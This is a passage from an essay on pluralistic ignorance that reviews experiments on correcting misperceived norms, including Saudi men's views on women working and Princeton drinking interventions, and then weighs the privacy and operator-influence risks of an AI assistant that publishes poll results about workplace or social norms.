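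Nobody appears to have tested the whole loop in a human community. A company could test it by turning on the reminders in randomly chosen departments and holding secret ballots in every department before and after. It would also need to ask employees what they think their colleagues believe, since a misleading reminder should affect those guesses first.

### Telling Saudi men what other men think

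A system could instead reveal that people dislike the norm. The best evidence on what might follow comes from an experiment in *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020). In October 2017, the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and each knew 15 of the others on average.

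In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that 63% of the others in the room had agreed, although the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About 72% guessed too low.

A later national survey of about 1,500 married men suggests that a desire to look modern doesn't explain the result. In that survey, 82% agreed when asked directly, and a list experiment estimated support at 80%.

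Half the men in the Riyadh study, chosen at random, then saw a chart of how the men in their session had answered. Afterwards every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who hadn't seen the chart, 23% chose the job service, compared with 32% of those who had. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34%. Among men who had overestimated it, the rate went from 31% to 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. We would expect this pattern if the chart worked by correcting beliefs, though the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

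Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone and asked what their wives had done:

| Wife's work outside the home | Husband hadn't seen the chart | Husband had seen the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Had an interview | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Had a job | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The percentages correspond to 11 women versus 31 for applications, 2 versus 11 for interviews and 14 versus 18 for jobs. The rise in applications is fairly convincing, but the difference in employment is not statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect. J-PAL's *The Impact of Correcting Men's Misperceptions of Beliefs about Gender* describes a much larger project on the same question, with 25,000 married couples in India.

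These figures also depend on what husbands reported, and men who had learned that their neighbours approved may have been more willing to mention a wife's job search. Some of the extra applications may have come from the job service, which emailed weekly listings. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the service's effect from a lasting change in beliefs. But beliefs did change, since men who had seen the chart guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women working, while the other men guessed 44%. Even the higher guess was well below the 87% support in the sessions, so the men seem to have applied only part of what they learned to the wider neighbourhood.

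A second experiment measured women's own choices instead of relying on husbands' reports. A survey company contacted about 300 women who had expressed interest in phone work from home. It let them choose between that job and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a randomly chosen group of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. The information raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up for it from 15% to about 26%.

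These results suggest that disclosure can help people act on views they already hold. They don't show whether people would stop criticising others, the change that would affect a norm learner's data. A single percentage may also miss part of the disagreement, since a man may think that women should be allowed to work and still worry about the children. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how such work affects families.

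### Discussions and posters about drinking

Schroeder and Prentice tested disclosure in person with 452 first-year students at Princeton. Students watched a short video of social scenes involving alcohol, then talked for 20 minutes. Some groups discussed how students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking, while the others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol.

Four to six months later, the researchers followed up 143 of the students. Those who had discussed the misjudgement reported an average of 3.1 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.05. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.05). Schroeder and Prentice assigned students by residential group but analysed them as individuals. Students who live together may influence one another's drinking, so the evidence is probably weaker than it appears from the p-value. The study also had no group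 without a discussion, so the difference could have arisen because the talk about decisions increased drinking, though the researchers think that unlikely.

The discussion didn't work by giving students a more accurate picture of their peers. At the start, students rated the average student 0.78 points more comfortable with drinking than themselves on an 11-point scale. By the follow-up the gap had shrunk to 0.25, but by about the same amount whichever discussion they had attended.

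Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion instead weakened the norm's influence. Among students who had talked about drinking decisions, those who feared others' disapproval drank more than average, however comfortable they thought their peers were with drinking. Among students who had learned about the misjudgement, this fear made no such difference. Hearing other people admit their doubts may therefore matter more than learning the right number, and an assistant can't reproduce that experience by privately quoting a poll result.

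Many colleges have tried the cheaper method of advertising the number, for example by telling students that most of them have no more than four drinks at a party. A three-year study of 18 colleges linked such campaigns to lower estimates of other students' drinking and to less drinking. But a national comparison found that drinking did not fall at colleges that ran campaigns, and rose on some measures. Colleges where drinking was getting worse may have been more likely to start a campaign, which would make the campaigns look less effective than they were.

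The campaigns may often fail because students don't believe them. In *Misperceiving the College Drinking Norm and Related Problems*, a national study, students' perception of how much their peers drank predicted their own drinking better than the actual campus norm did. High-risk drinking was lower at the few colleges where students who had received prevention information also had less exaggerated perceptions. These findings are only correlations, and heavy drinkers may overestimate others' drinking because their friends drink heavily too.

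HealthDay's *Reality of Campus Drinking Can Cut Use* (2003) reports more encouraging results from the University of North Carolina. But the programmes it recommends also warn about alcohol's effects on health, so it is hard to tell how much the correction contributes on its own.

Researchers have found that students doubt these messages when their own or their friends' drinking seems to contradict them. An assistant that told employees that 70% of the office didn't mind early departures would meet the same doubt, because they would still hear nine critical comments for every one in defence.

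### Why strict cultures may need more than a poll

Gavrilets and colleagues suggest publicising accurate polls in loose cultures, where attitudes change faster than people's beliefs about what others think. In tight cultures, where people punish deviance, they think it is more effective to make dissent safer, for example through anonymity or legal protection.

Their formula for choosing a side shows why. Consider an employee who only slightly favours leaving at five (*y* = 0.1) and thinks her colleagues are strongly against it (*ỹ* = −0.7). A poll persuades her that they mildly favour it (*ỹ* = 0.3). With the same benefit and invented weights as in the earlier loose and tight offices, and two possible costs of taking a side, she would choose as follows:

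| | Before the poll | After the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Loose office, cost 0.2 | Abstains | Supports leaving |
| Tight office, cost 0.6 | Abstains | Abstains |
| Tight office, cost 0.2 | Supports staying | Supports leaving |

In the loose office, the poll is enough to get her to speak up. In the tight office with a high cost, she believes the poll but stays quiet unless the cost falls as well. The last row shows that lowering the cost without correcting her beliefs is risky, because she then speaks up for the norm she thinks everyone wants. This happens because the cost in the model is the same for taking either side, so a rule that protected only dissenters would not have this effect.

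The loose office has the advantage in this example because dissenters lose less there. Gavrilets and colleagues simulated tight and loose cultures with the same losses from dissent, though they expect real dissenters to lose more in tight ones. If the losses were equal, correcting beliefs could matter more in a tight culture, because people there give more weight to what others think. The recommendation therefore depends on dissenters losing more in tight cultures and on people believing the poll, which the model doesn't represent.

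The Saudi experiment is compatible with this account. Norms about women's work were strict, but a man could sign his wife up for the job service without telling anyone his opinion. The chart clearly affected sign-ups and job applications, which neighbours could not easily see. It had no detectable effect on whether wives worked outside the home, which neighbours could see, but the small sample may also explain that result.

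### The risks of disclosure

Even a total can expose individuals. If a team of five learns that none of its members minds early departures, everyone's answer is public. In larger groups, comparing two totals can reveal one person's answer. Suppose an office reports that 30 of 100 employees disapprove, and a week later, after one person resigns, that 29 of 99 do. If nobody has changed their mind, the person who left must have disapproved. An assistant that answers questions about any group at any time would make such comparisons easy.

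Bursztyn and colleagues took more care to keep the men's names separate from their answers. The survey company's staff had the names but never saw the answers, while the researchers had the answers but not the names. A company that runs its own assistant would find it hard to separate the two so completely, particularly if the assistant infers employees' opinions from their private messages.

The published figure may also be wrong. If a learner borrowed Ashby's rates for Brook and published its estimate of 80% private disapproval instead of the true 20%, it would make a mistaken impression look like fact. If it understated disapproval instead, employees who trusted the assistant would leave at five and meet sincere disapproval. A false figure might also be hard to retract, since the figure given to the Saudi men still influenced them months later. This is another reason for a system to publish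 only the results of secret ballots.

Revealing an accurate figure for how many people privately hold a view can do harm when they are hiding prejudice. As Ross and Wang note, Americans who stopped hiding nativist views after the 2016 election might still face disapproval from at least half the population, but could now expect protection from President Trump, his party and sympathetic media. A system that told landlords how many of their peers would privately prefer to reject foreign tenants could have a similar effect. The tenants would bear the consequences without having been consulted about publishing the figure.

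Withholding such results requires someone to decide which ones people see, which gives the system's operator influence over which norms change. The operator can use this influence without lying. For example, an employer could publish a poll showing that staff don't mind weekend emails and withhold another showing that most of them resent unpaid overtime. Designers of campaigns against drinking already select facts by looking for healthy behaviours that a majority reports and building messages around them.

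Disclosure by an interested party can be benign. The kingdom's Human Resources Development Fund partly paid for the Saudi research, and the men who saw the chart received accurate information about their neighbours. But the operator of an assistant used by a whole workplace or country could make similar disclosures about any norm it chose. Ross and Wang think pluralistic ignorance can fade faster than usual if one highly credible source captures most people's attention, and a popular assistant might be such a source. Operators should therefore commit in advance to publishing every poll they run, except results that would expose individuals or endanger the people a norm protects. Someone other than the operator should decide when an exception applies, and members should be able to request their own polls.
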